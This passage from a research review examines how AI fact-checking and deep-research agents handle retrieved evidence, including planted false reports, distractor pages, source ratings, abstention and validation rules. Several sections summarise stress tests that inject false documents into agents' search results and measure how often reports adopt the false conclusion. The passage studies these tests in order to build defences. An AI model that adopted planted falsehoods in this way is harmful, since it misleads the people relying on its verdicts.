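*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose that an agent has seen the false report and needs m more steps to find the records that refute it. Before each step, there is a chance s that it stops and accepts the report. If every search succeeds and the agent always answers correctly once it has the refutation, then:

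chance of a false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a 20% chance at each step of stopping before it finds the refutation, it is wrong 20% of the time when the refutation is one step away and 67% of the time when it is five steps away. A bigger search budget doesn't change this, because an agent that has stopped doesn't use the rest of its budget.

The obvious remedy is to make the true records easier to reach, and this helped GPT-5.4. In the run used for these experiments, the model answered 12 of the 100 questions correctly. It answered 63 correctly when a report that stated the true answer directly replaced one set of records. When the prompt contained all the records, so the model didn't need to search, it answered 91 correctly with the false report present and all 100 without it.

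GPT-5.4 could therefore reason well enough from the records, and most of the difficulty was in collecting them. In practice, nobody can put all the right records in the prompt without already knowing which ones matter. But a fact-checking system could have direct access to court registers, official statistics or company filings, and *DRNOISE* gives some reason to expect this to help.

The test is deliberately unbalanced, since finding the false answer takes one document and finding the true one takes several. In practice, someone often directly denies a false story within a day or two, which is closer to the condition in which GPT-5.4 scored 63. The agents were also answering questions rather than judging claims. Given a claim such as "Orison Fabrication met both conditions", an agent would at least know what to check.

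### Does cross-checking help?

Another remedy is to tell the model to check what it finds. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score on *DRNOISE* from 12 to 28 out of 100, and two prompts that told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. Those two prompts target the exact trick in the test, so the general instruction is a better guide to how much prompting helps when the builder doesn't know the danger in advance.

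Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested cross-checking on longer investigations that end in a written report. They used two open agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and added documents supporting it to the agents' search results, without publishing anything online.

No report adopted the false conclusion without the added documents, but adding one false document led 54.7% to adopt it on average. Adding more made little difference, with the share peaking at 61.0% for three documents and falling to 58.3% for five. The false documents had about the same effect near the top of the search results as near the bottom, so moving reliable pages up the list may do little good if the false page is still on it.

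Models could recognise these documents as false when that was their only task. A document entered the test only after five models with search had rejected it. The agents therefore seem to fail less because they cannot check documents than because they do not do so during a long task.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction at the start to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. These are the shares of reports that adopted the false conclusion, from the best to the worst of the three models:

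| Defence | Reports with the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction at the start | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but the benefit varied widely. With Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports were still wrong when both were used, more than with either one alone (57% and 58%). The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation. Cross-checking works best when the second source is independent of the first, which it isn't if both repeat the same rumour.

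When the false documents entered at the start, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion. That rose to 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote the report, probably because the agent had no further chance to find contrary evidence. This suggests that a live system should check any late addition before the final verdict.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files. A system might reasonably give more weight to a user's file than to a web page, so these figures may overstate the risk from web pages.

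### Facts that change quickly

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions whose answers change over days or weeks, and all 13 did better with search. On 144 questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%.

To find the cause of the remaining errors, the team reran the model with only the pages that contained the answer. If it succeeded, they put the other retrieved pages back. If it then failed again, they attributed the error to those other pages, which were the main cause of error for the two best models, ahead of searches that missed the answer.

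They then built fixed packets to see which pages do the most harm. Some contained outdated pages, and some also had pages that answered a slightly different question. For the Album of the Year question, for instance, one such page from 2026 gives the record among performing artists only. The most hostile packets also contained old pages with a new date and pages with an invented answer. The total amount of distracting text was about the same each time. These are the accuracy scores, in percent:

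| Packet | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| With redated and invented pages as well | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages misled models the least. In older tests, the correct page is nearly always the newest one, so a model can succeed by picking the page with the latest date. This fails when someone republishes an old story under a new date.

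The models also relied heavily on web addresses. Swapping the addresses of true and false pages, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping the dates of current and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3. The false pages had obviously dubious addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". Real hoaxes may have more plausible addresses, so the results with hidden addresses probably better indicate how the models would handle them.

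Hu and colleagues tested a filter in which the model first reads each page and discards any that seem irrelevant or unreliable. On the most hostile packets, the filter raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% with page addresses visible and from 34.0% to 43.1% without them. Qwen gained about as much, but GLM fell from 34.8% to 19.8% with addresses visible, so a weak filter can be worse than none. On packets that mixed only outdated and off-target pages, the filter lowered even GPT-5.4 mini's and Qwen's scores by about three points.

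### Do source ratings help?

If models already use source names as a clue, giving them better information about the sources may help. Ge and colleagues tested this on 611 claims for which, according to GPT-4, Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. They tried three ways of using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the reliability of news outlets. The system could discard pages from unreliable outlets, move pages from reliable outlets up the list, or show the judge a description of each outlet next to its text.

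Because 486 of the 611 claims were false, macro F1 is a better guide here than accuracy. These are the scores out of 100 for two open models that answered directly:

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Discard pages from unreliable outlets | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank pages partly by reliability | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Show the judge a description of each outlet | 68.0 | 73.1 |

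Showing the descriptions worked best but added only about two points. The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama, but this gain doesn't appear when the same prompt is compared with and without descriptions. Discarding pages changed almost nothing, and ranking pages by reliability made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most reliable outlet often doesn't have the most relevant evidence. A respected newspaper's profile of Pogba, for example, may not mention the rumour at all.

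Ratings also miss many bad pages. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in this collection as unreliable. Human annotators relying on instinct did no better, judging 69.8% of those flagged sources trustworthy. Adding descriptions of unrated outlets written by a language model was not clearly better than using the expert ratings alone.

A good source rating doesn't guarantee a correct article either. Meng and colleagues note that the *New York Times* published 278 corrections to its online news in September 2024. Even a good newspaper's early reports on a fast-moving event can be wrong.

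Most of the research agents tested also discounted weak sources only a little. When the false report in *DRNOISE* looked like an anonymous forum post instead of a trade review, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 35 out of 100, which still left most answers wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the share of reports with the false conclusion was 61.0% when the source seemed authoritative and 46.2% when it didn't. For Gemini Deep Research, the share fell much further, from 54% to 8%.

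### Permission to abstain

When the evidence can't settle a claim, the best verdict is usually "not enough information". Search makes models less likely to give it. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. A larger document collection may worsen this problem in fact-checking because it gives models more text on which to base an unwarranted firm verdict.

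Prompts can reverse the loss. Xie and colleagues tested several on six models with search:

| Prompt | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| States that declining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Gives examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Asks first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |

The gain of 10 to 13 points outweighs the loss of less than two, and adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort. The team also expanded the collection with documents stating that the questions had no answer. This raised the share to only 53.8%, perhaps because the search often ranked those documents too low to reach the models.

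Even with the best prompt, the models answered more than a third of the questions that have no answer. The scoring in many tests also discourages abstention. RAGuard and the headline test by Meng and colleagues both count abstention as an error, so tuning a system to do well on them will tend to make it guess.

An abstention is most useful if someone then investigates the claim. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* concludes that claims about new events may need people to help check them, because existing sources can't settle them. For the claim about an eruption near Worcester, phoning someone in the town would be more useful than another search.

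## When the right evidence is found, does the model use it?

The verdict can be wrong even when the search succeeds. The judge may misread the passage, abstain although the passage settles the claim, or never open the page that contains it. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors from failed searches, so a builder can't use it to decide whether to improve the search or the judge.

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these causes. They checked 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC, each against both a small store and a full one.

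The small stores hold only evidence that the datasets' annotators had marked. All the FEVER claims share one store of 46 passages, and the FEVER 2.0 claims share another of 52. Each AVeriTeC claim has its own store of one to ten questions with the annotators' answers. The full store is a complete copy of Wikipedia for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. The judge, Qwen 3.5 (an open model with 9 billion parameters), and the limits on the evidence packet were the same throughout.

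Almost any search method will find the evidence in a 46-passage store, so results from the small stores mostly show errors made after retrieval rather than differences between search methods.

### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

A single search of the small stores retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The final verdict was still wrong for 78 of the 293 claims, and in 56 of those cases the judge had everything the annotators had marked as evidence. Accuracy was 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC.

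Of those 56 errors, 33 were abstentions on claims labelled supported or refuted. The judge itself abstained on 15 of these claims. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the program that checks its replies changed to "not enough information".

One of the 18 is a FEVER claim that Labor Day "is incapable of honouring" what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search returned the Wikipedia sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly marked the sentence as refuting the claim and gave the same conclusion in its written justification, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no passage marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", when the correct verdict was "refuted".

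Four other claims went wrong in the same way. All five were labelled refuted, but the judge wrote "supported" each time. Two of them, including the Labor Day claim, contain a negation, which may have contributed to the error. The order of the reply may also matter, because the judge appears to state a verdict near the start, before it has finished reasoning. The program could have corrected all five by taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages, but its rules only allowed it to abstain.

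### What the validation rules cost

The rules are meant to stop the system from giving a verdict that it can't tie to a source. There are four:

- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the judge confidently marked the same way.
- A verdict of supported also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
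- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when.

In the small stores, the rules changed 24 verdicts to not enough information:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts lost | Errors corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Reporting words | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
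| Conflicting evidence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The coverage rule changed nothing here. Overall, the rules made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims, with one more correct verdict on FEVER and none lost on FEVER 2.0. On AVeriTeC they removed nine correct verdicts and corrected three wrong ones, which reduced the total correct from 71 to 65. Always answering "refuted" would have got 66 right, but with a balanced accuracy of only 25%, compared with the system's 57.6%.

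The rule on reporting words caused most of the wrongly withheld verdicts, partly because a simple word list triggers it. One claim was that Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, had declared its first coronavirus case by March 11, 2020. The judge correctly refuted it from a passage saying that the county had no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the second check, which withheld the verdict. Another claim, about the share of Nigeria's revenue that "goes to states", triggered it because the program treated "states" as a verb.

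The check was also too strict about real attributions because it accepted only an explicit denial as a refutation. As a result, it blocked correct verdicts on quotations that came from satirical websites. AVeriTeC contains many claims about what someone said, which helps explain why the rules hurt performance so much more there than on Wikipedia claims.

These are faults in one program, and a better trigger would fix some of them. Readers also have good reason to want a verdict that points to a passage, even if it is somewhat less accurate. But no one could have spotted the problem from the final scores, because it looked the same as a judge abstaining too often. Pavlíček and colleagues found it only because they had saved each verdict before the rules changed it.

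### When the judge itself abstains

The 15 claims on which the judge chose to abstain are more debatable. One is that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. In the evidence it is described as a science-fiction film, and the judge answered that this doesn't rule out horror. FEVER's label is "refuted", but the judge's answer is reasonable, since a film can belong to two genres just as Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian.

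The judge's caution is harder to defend on AVeriTeC. For four claims, the evidence traced the story to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge did not accept this as evidence about the event itself. A human fact-checker would normally call such a story false. Four other claims needed a further step the judge didn't take, such as dividing one stated number by another to check a percentage.

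Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed this sorting of the 15 cases, and no human checked it independently. The split between abstentions by the judge and changes by the rules is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

Models were also too strict in *Peerify* (2026), which tests how well they check statements from peer reviews against the paper under review. *Peerify* examines 150 errors on claims drawn from the reviewed papers. In 83, the model had the right passage but didn't label the claim supported because some detail, such as an exact count, didn't appear word for word. In another 54, the search missed the passage.

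### Ten judges with the same evidence

A small model might simply judge evidence poorly, so Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same packets to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. The table shows six of these models. Abstentions are final verdicts of "not enough information" on the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", and the last column shows the net change in correct verdicts due to the rules.

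| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Abstentions | Effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 | −3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 | −15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 | 0 |

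Larger models were not clearly better. Of the ten models, the 9-billion-parameter one abstained least and scored highest on AVeriTeC, though it may have had an advantage because the team built the system around it.

Of the ten judges' 476 abstentions, 391 were the judges' own and the rules caused the other 85. The judges often abstained on the same claims. At least seven of the ten abstained on each of 26 claims, and none abstained on another 76, so part of the difficulty comes from the claims, their evidence or their labels.

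The rules' effect depended heavily on how a model filled in its reply. Muse Glimmer often marked a claim as supported but also marked the evidence as covering only part of it, and the coverage rule alone changed 15 of its verdicts. Other models also made the Labor Day error. Eight of the ten models sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own marks on the passages, and in 19 of these 27 cases the marks pointed to the right label.

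This comparison used an earlier prompt and left out the check on reporting words. The team also didn't verify that every packet was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been justified. None of the ten judges was a leading commercial model.

### The same claims against full collections

Accuracy fell sharply when the search had to find the evidence among millions of passages. The table compares the single search with the more elaborate designs. Each cell gives accuracy in the small store, then in the full one, except in the last column, which gives the number of language-model calls per claim in the full stores.

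| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 → 62.0% | 74.2 → 57.0% | 65.0 → 36.0% | about 1 |
| Sufficiency check after each search | 81.0 → 65.0% | 68.8 → 55.9% | 65.0 → 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Questions written in advance | 81.0 → 63.0% | 69.9 → 57.0% | 64.0 → 37.0% | about 4.6 |
| Search agent | 80.0 → 66.0% | 66.7 → 51.6% | 65.0 → 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

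The single search lost 17 to 29 points. On Wikipedia, nearly all of the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". The system got 24 of 34 such FEVER claims right with the small store and 6 with the full one. On FEVER 2.0, it went from 25 of 31 to 8. Results hardly changed on claims that Wikipedia can settle, going from 57 to 56 correct on FEVER and from 44 to 45 on FEVER 2.0.

The small stores had made abstention easy because they contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects. Although the judge wouldn't call a science-fiction film "not horror", it treated these pages as enough for a firm verdict when, according to the labels, they didn't settle the claims. Of its 51 errors on claims with this label, 48 were verdicts of supported or refuted, and the other three were technical failures.

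Some of those answers may have been right. Kolli and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed with FEVER's "not enough info" labels, and Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the new verdicts were supported by good evidence. But here the system searched the same Wikipedia that the labels refer to, so wrong labels are less likely to explain such a large change.

On AVeriTeC, the loss was mainly on claims with a definite answer. Of 66 refuted claims, the number the system got right fell from 42 to 20. The full store is much larger, which makes the search harder, but it also contains web pages instead of the annotators' answers. Those answers can state the conclusion outright, which a web page may not do, so the harder search doesn't explain all of the 29-point drop.

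The full AVeriTeC collection also appears to have gaps, although it is supposed to contain the pages the annotators used. Matching pages by web address, Pavlíček and colleagues found every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims that cite one. The search returned all the cited pages for just six. But accuracy also halved, from 66.7% to 33.3%, on the 39 claims with no cited pages missing, so missing pages can't fully explain the drop.

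The next table sorts the single search's errors by the first point where the known evidence was missing. It covers only claims with annotated evidence, so it leaves out the Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information".

| What went wrong | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
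| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |

In the full stores, most errors coincided with missing evidence. A builder who tested only the small stores would miss this and conclude that the judge caused almost all the errors. The last row isn't strictly comparable, because for AVeriTeC in the full stores it only means that some passage from each cited page reached the judge, and that passage may not have been the one that mattered. Missing evidence also doesn't prove that the search caused the error, since another page might have settled the claim.

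### More searching, little gain

The single search failed to retrieve complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, so extra searches of the full stores could have found more. But the sufficiency check and the questions written in advance each completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. In the main runs, their accuracy ranged from two points below that of the single search to three points above it, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

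The search agent did four points better on FEVER and six better on AVeriTeC, but five worse on FEVER 2.0. None of these differences was statistically clear. The agent delivered complete evidence less often than the single search, so better evidence probably doesn't explain its gains. Many of the gains came on claims labelled "not enough information", where the agent abstained more often.

The team then ran the agent and the single search on 714 Wikipedia claims they had not used before. The agent made 8.8 model calls per claim and scored 1.5 points lower than the single search. The uncertainty range was 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, so a large benefit on this kind of claim is unlikely, at least with this model. A larger model might plan its searches better, and the team did not run a second test on AVeriTeC, where the agent had looked most promising.

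The new claims also provide a check on the main experiment for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, though not for AVeriTeC. The team had used all 293 original claims while developing the system, which could have inflated the results. On the new claims, the single search scored 63.4% on FEVER and 52.4% on FEVER 2.0, fairly close to the original 62.0% and 57.0%.

### Different verdicts on the same evidence

Small differences between these systems are hard to interpret because the judge didn't always give the same answer twice. Pavlíček and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely output every time and fixed its random seed, which should make its replies repeatable. They ran the single search twice. With the small stores, the judge received identical requests in both runs for all 293 claims, but its final verdict changed for 20. With the full stores, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed.

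Many, but not all, of the changes cancelled out. On FEVER 2.0, accuracy in the full store was 57.0% in one run and 51.6% in the other, a gap as large as most of the differences between search designs.

One possible cause is caching. A server can save its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The reused and fresh calculations may add numbers in a different order, and because computers round at each step, the results can differ slightly. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it.

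*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this effect on 80 tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns. Repeated runs matched exactly with reuse switched off, but with it on, a small Qwen model took a different path from the run without reuse in 37.4% of tasks. The rate rose to 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits, in the same format that Pavlíček and colleagues used. A separate test on school mathematics found no clear change in overall accuracy, because some answers became correct and others became wrong. The tool-use tasks are much longer than a single verdict, which gives small differences more chances to grow, so their rates don't carry over directly to fact checks.

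Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test whether caching was the cause, but they repeated the full-store runs without constantly reloading the model, and verdicts on identical requests then changed much less often. In that repeat, the sufficiency check did one to four points better than the single search, correcting seven verdicts and making one correct verdict wrong. This gain could plausibly be chance, and it recovers only a small part of the 17 to 29 points lost.

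A verdict that changes on a second run is a sign to users that the case is close. In research, a two-point gain from a single run may be noise.

### Answering from the snippet

The judge in these experiments always received the evidence in its prompt. A model that runs its own web search must also decide whether to open the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* studies that decision using 225 facts that changed after the models were trained, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive.

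In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered that he was, citing an article on PayPal's site. The article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

To compare models fairly, the researchers gave every model the same ten search results for each fact, whatever it searched for. Each result showed a title, address and snippet, and the models could open the pages. The page with the correct answer was always on the list. The researchers had to add it for 62 of the 223 facts in this part of the study, so real searches would do somewhat worse.

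The models then judged claims containing either the old or the new fact. The first two columns below give their accuracy. The last two, which cover all tasks in the study, show how often a model that searched opened no page and how often an answer cited a page that contradicted it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Closed-book | With search | No page opened | Contradicted by its citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
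| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6 | 89.6 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6 | 93.8 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0 | 93.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1 | 92.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7 | 77.2 | 64.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 47.6 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 9.4 |

Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points. The real benefit is larger, because these figures leave out abstentions and most models abstained more often without search.

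The three configurations that usually opened no page were also the least accurate with search. Across all the models, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, and 6.4% were contradicted by their own citation. When the model opened a page and cited it, those rates were 1.3% and 2.3%.

These comparisons don't prove that skipping the page caused the errors, since weaker models also skipped more pages. With OpenAI's own live search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases, yet it judged 97.5% of claims correctly. Snippets can be enough when they contain the current fact.

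Search snippets are riskier when old and new facts appear side by side. For the sports facts, the snippets included the player's current club 72% of the time and the former club 70% of the time. Among the open models, 20.2% of the sports answers based on snippets alone were out of date. For changes to drug labels, the snippets contained the new information only 8% of the time, so a model usually had to open the page to find it.

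A smaller experiment gives better evidence about cause. The researchers took 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club, and either let the model search or put the athlete's current Wikipedia page directly in the prompt. These are the numbers of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | No evidence | Had to search | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
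| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures and made no mistakes once it had the page, so its problem was getting to the text. Qwen still accepted eight false claims when it had the right page. It accepted only one with no evidence, but every claim in this test was false, so a model could do well just by tending to reject claims.

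To see why a model can fail even with the page in its prompt, the researchers checked which club each layer of the network favoured. In Qwen's failures, the new club led in some earlier layers, but the old one overtook it in the last layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, whereas in Gemma the old club led throughout. The prompts in this test also stated the old club as a fact, so the page conflicted with other text in the prompt as well as with the model's memory.

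Repeating the question after each opened page helped a little, fixing 41 of 157 failures on a task where the model had to spot one outdated line in a list of facts. The researchers reran only the failures, so some of these might have succeeded on a second try without the repeated question.

### Is finding or reading the bottleneck?

Pavlíček and colleagues and *Retrieved but Not Read* both found that having the right evidence available doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Both made the evidence easy to find: one used tiny stores, and the other used a list that always included the right page. These setups are good for studying how models use evidence, but they can't show how often the search would fail in practice.

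The failures also differ. Gemma's errors came from not opening the page, so a system that puts the full text in the prompt would avoid most of them. Pavlíček and colleagues' system already did that. Its remaining errors came from the judge's standard of proof, mistakes in the judge's structured replies, and the validation rules, so opening more pages wouldn't fix them.

Other studies also disagree about the main bottleneck. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* concludes that it is the search. Replacing retrieved text with the annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points on four datasets. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was tested on 63 AVeriTeC claims and got 51 right with no evidence, 24 with text from a simple keyword search and 55 with the annotators' evidence. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical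 claims, a model scored 0.331 with no evidence, 0.343 with text retrieved from PubMed and 0.648 with the reference evidence.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that models' failures on questions about fast-changing facts more often involved mistakes after retrieval than poor queries or missing evidence. Among the failures they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% involved a poor query or missing evidence, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

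The quality of the search probably explains much of this disagreement. Hu and colleagues' main results for GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's own search tool. The same model's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both lower than without any search. When the search tool is good, the remaining errors come mostly from misreading the evidence, while missing evidence is more likely to be the main problem with a poor tool.

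Tests with reference evidence can also exaggerate the importance of search. AVeriTeC's reference evidence is made up of answers people wrote while working out the verdict, so it is easier to use than any web page. Even a perfect search would therefore probably recover fewer than the 31 claims that separate Claude's two results with evidence.

To find out which problem a system has, a builder can take a sample of its errors and give the judge the right passages by hand, as ordinary page text. If the verdicts become correct, the search or the choice of passages needs work. If they don't, another search will add to the cost without fixing the errors.

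## What does two-stage retrieval cost, and what does it buy?

"Two-stage retrieval" can refer to two designs. In one, the system searches for similar news and then looks up background facts. In the other, a fast search finds candidates and a reranker reorders them. Reranking mostly adds computing time, while the background lookup adds searches and model calls.

### Similar news, then background facts

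*Collaborative Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MRCD, a system that labels social media posts about a new event as real or fake before anyone has labelled any posts about that event. It pairs a language model, such as Llama 3 8B, with a small classifier trained on posts about earlier events.

For each post, the system takes these steps:

- It searches Bing's news service and a stored collection of articles, and BM25 picks the four articles most similar to the post.
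- It gives each article a random label, "realistic" or "unrealistic".
- The language model lists the key names in the post, and the system fetches information on them from Wikipedia.
- The language model reads all this text and answers "real" or "fake".
- The small classifier gives its own label without the retrieved text.

Earlier research had found that examples help a model more by resembling the test item than by having correct labels, so randomly labelled examples can still be useful. In a check on the Twitter16 dataset, Llama 3 was 56.2% accurate with no examples, 57.8% with similar news and no labels, 60.4% with similar news and random labels, and 58.4% with correctly labelled posts about older events. These differences are small. Only the Wikipedia text serves as evidence in the usual sense, since a true news report can carry the label "unrealistic".

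If the language model and the classifier agree on a post's label, and the classifier is at least 80% confident, the system accepts the label. It then trains the classifier on the accepted posts and uses them as examples for the language model, and both models label the remaining posts again. After three rounds, the classifier alone labels whatever is left.

On Twitter16, the system had accepted labels for 763 of the 1,426 posts by the end of round three, which left 663, nearly half, to the classifier. The classifier was right on 87.9% of the accepted posts and 65.4% of the rest.

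The classifier therefore gives every final label. The retrieved text affects these labels only indirectly, by changing which posts the two models agree on and so what the classifier learns from. This makes MRCD an odd test of whether background facts help a judge, because the model that reads the facts never decides a case alone.

### What each step added

Zhou and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. These are the accuracy scores with Llama 3 as the language model and RoBERTa as the classifier:

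| Version | Pheme (469 posts) | Twitter16 (1,426 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.788 | 0.772 |
| Without Wikipedia | 0.769 | 0.761 |
| Without the live news search | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Without the stored articles | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| Without any similar news | 0.762 | 0.680 |
| Without repeated rounds | 0.717 | 0.678 |
| Classifier alone | 0.714 | 0.644 |

With the Wikipedia step, the system classified about 9 more posts correctly on Pheme and 16 more on Twitter16. The team gives a single score for each version, and differences this small could be due to chance. The gain might also be smaller on a new event, because the Pheme test posts concern the Germanwings crash of March 2015, which Wikipedia had covered for years by the time of the experiment.

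Adding similar news helped the system classify about 12 more posts correctly on Pheme and 131 more on Twitter16. The news came from live search and stored articles, and either source was nearly enough on its own. On Twitter16, the system got about 13 fewer posts right without the live search and about 20 fewer without the stored articles. A builder on a tight budget could probably manage with one source.

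The repeated rounds mattered most on both datasets, but too many can reduce accuracy. On Twitter16, the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.644 in round one to 0.772 in round three, then fell to 0.743 in round four and 0.711 in round five as more wrong labels entered its training data.

Zhou and colleagues say that the time and resources needed for their two retrieval steps are a limitation, but they don't report how much of either the steps used. Their counts for Twitter16 allow a rough estimate of the number of language-model calls. The model judged 1,426 posts in round one, 789 in round two and 698 in round three. Adding one call per post to pick out the names brings the total to 4,339, or about three calls per post. The system also ran a news search for each post and retrained the classifier twice.

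Delay may be a bigger obstacle than the number of calls, because the rounds work on a batch of posts about one event. A single new claim can't benefit until more posts arrive.

### Writing the facts into the model

*Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025), from the same group, describes a system that stores new facts in the language model itself. For each new event, the system adds a block of parameters to one layer of Llama 3 8B and trains it on Wikipedia facts and labelled posts about that event. It leaves the older blocks unchanged so that the model doesn't forget earlier events. A small routing network then chooses which two blocks to use for each input.

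With no examples in the prompt, the editing raised the language model's accuracy by only about one point, from 61.0% to 61.8% on Twitter16 and from 44.2% to 45.3% on Pheme. With eight similar labelled posts in the prompt, it raised accuracy more, from 67.2% to 70.6% on Twitter16 and from 65.9% to 70.2% on Pheme.

The system still fetches Wikipedia text for every post, so the editing did not replace retrieval. Across all five Pheme events, the full system scored 82.5%, compared with 80.0% without the Wikipedia text and 79.9% without the editing, so each added about 2.5 points.

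The new system also needs people to label posts, which MRCD did not require for a new event. The experiments set aside 20% of each event's posts for training and validation. For the 2,079 posts about the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting, that comes to about 416 labels, which is a lot of work while a story is still spreading. On the Germanwings posts, the accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 78.8% or 81.4% for MRCD, depending on the classifier. (The test posts were not exactly the same, since some had gone into training.)

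The system's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels than competing systems. With 5% of posts labelled, it scored 79.2% on Pheme, while the better of two competitors scored 74.7%. With 20% labelled, both competitors were slightly ahead in accuracy. The paper gives no running times and leaves computational efficiency to future work. Readers can't trace a fact to its source from an edited parameter, as they can from a passage in the prompt.

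### A fast search, then a reranker

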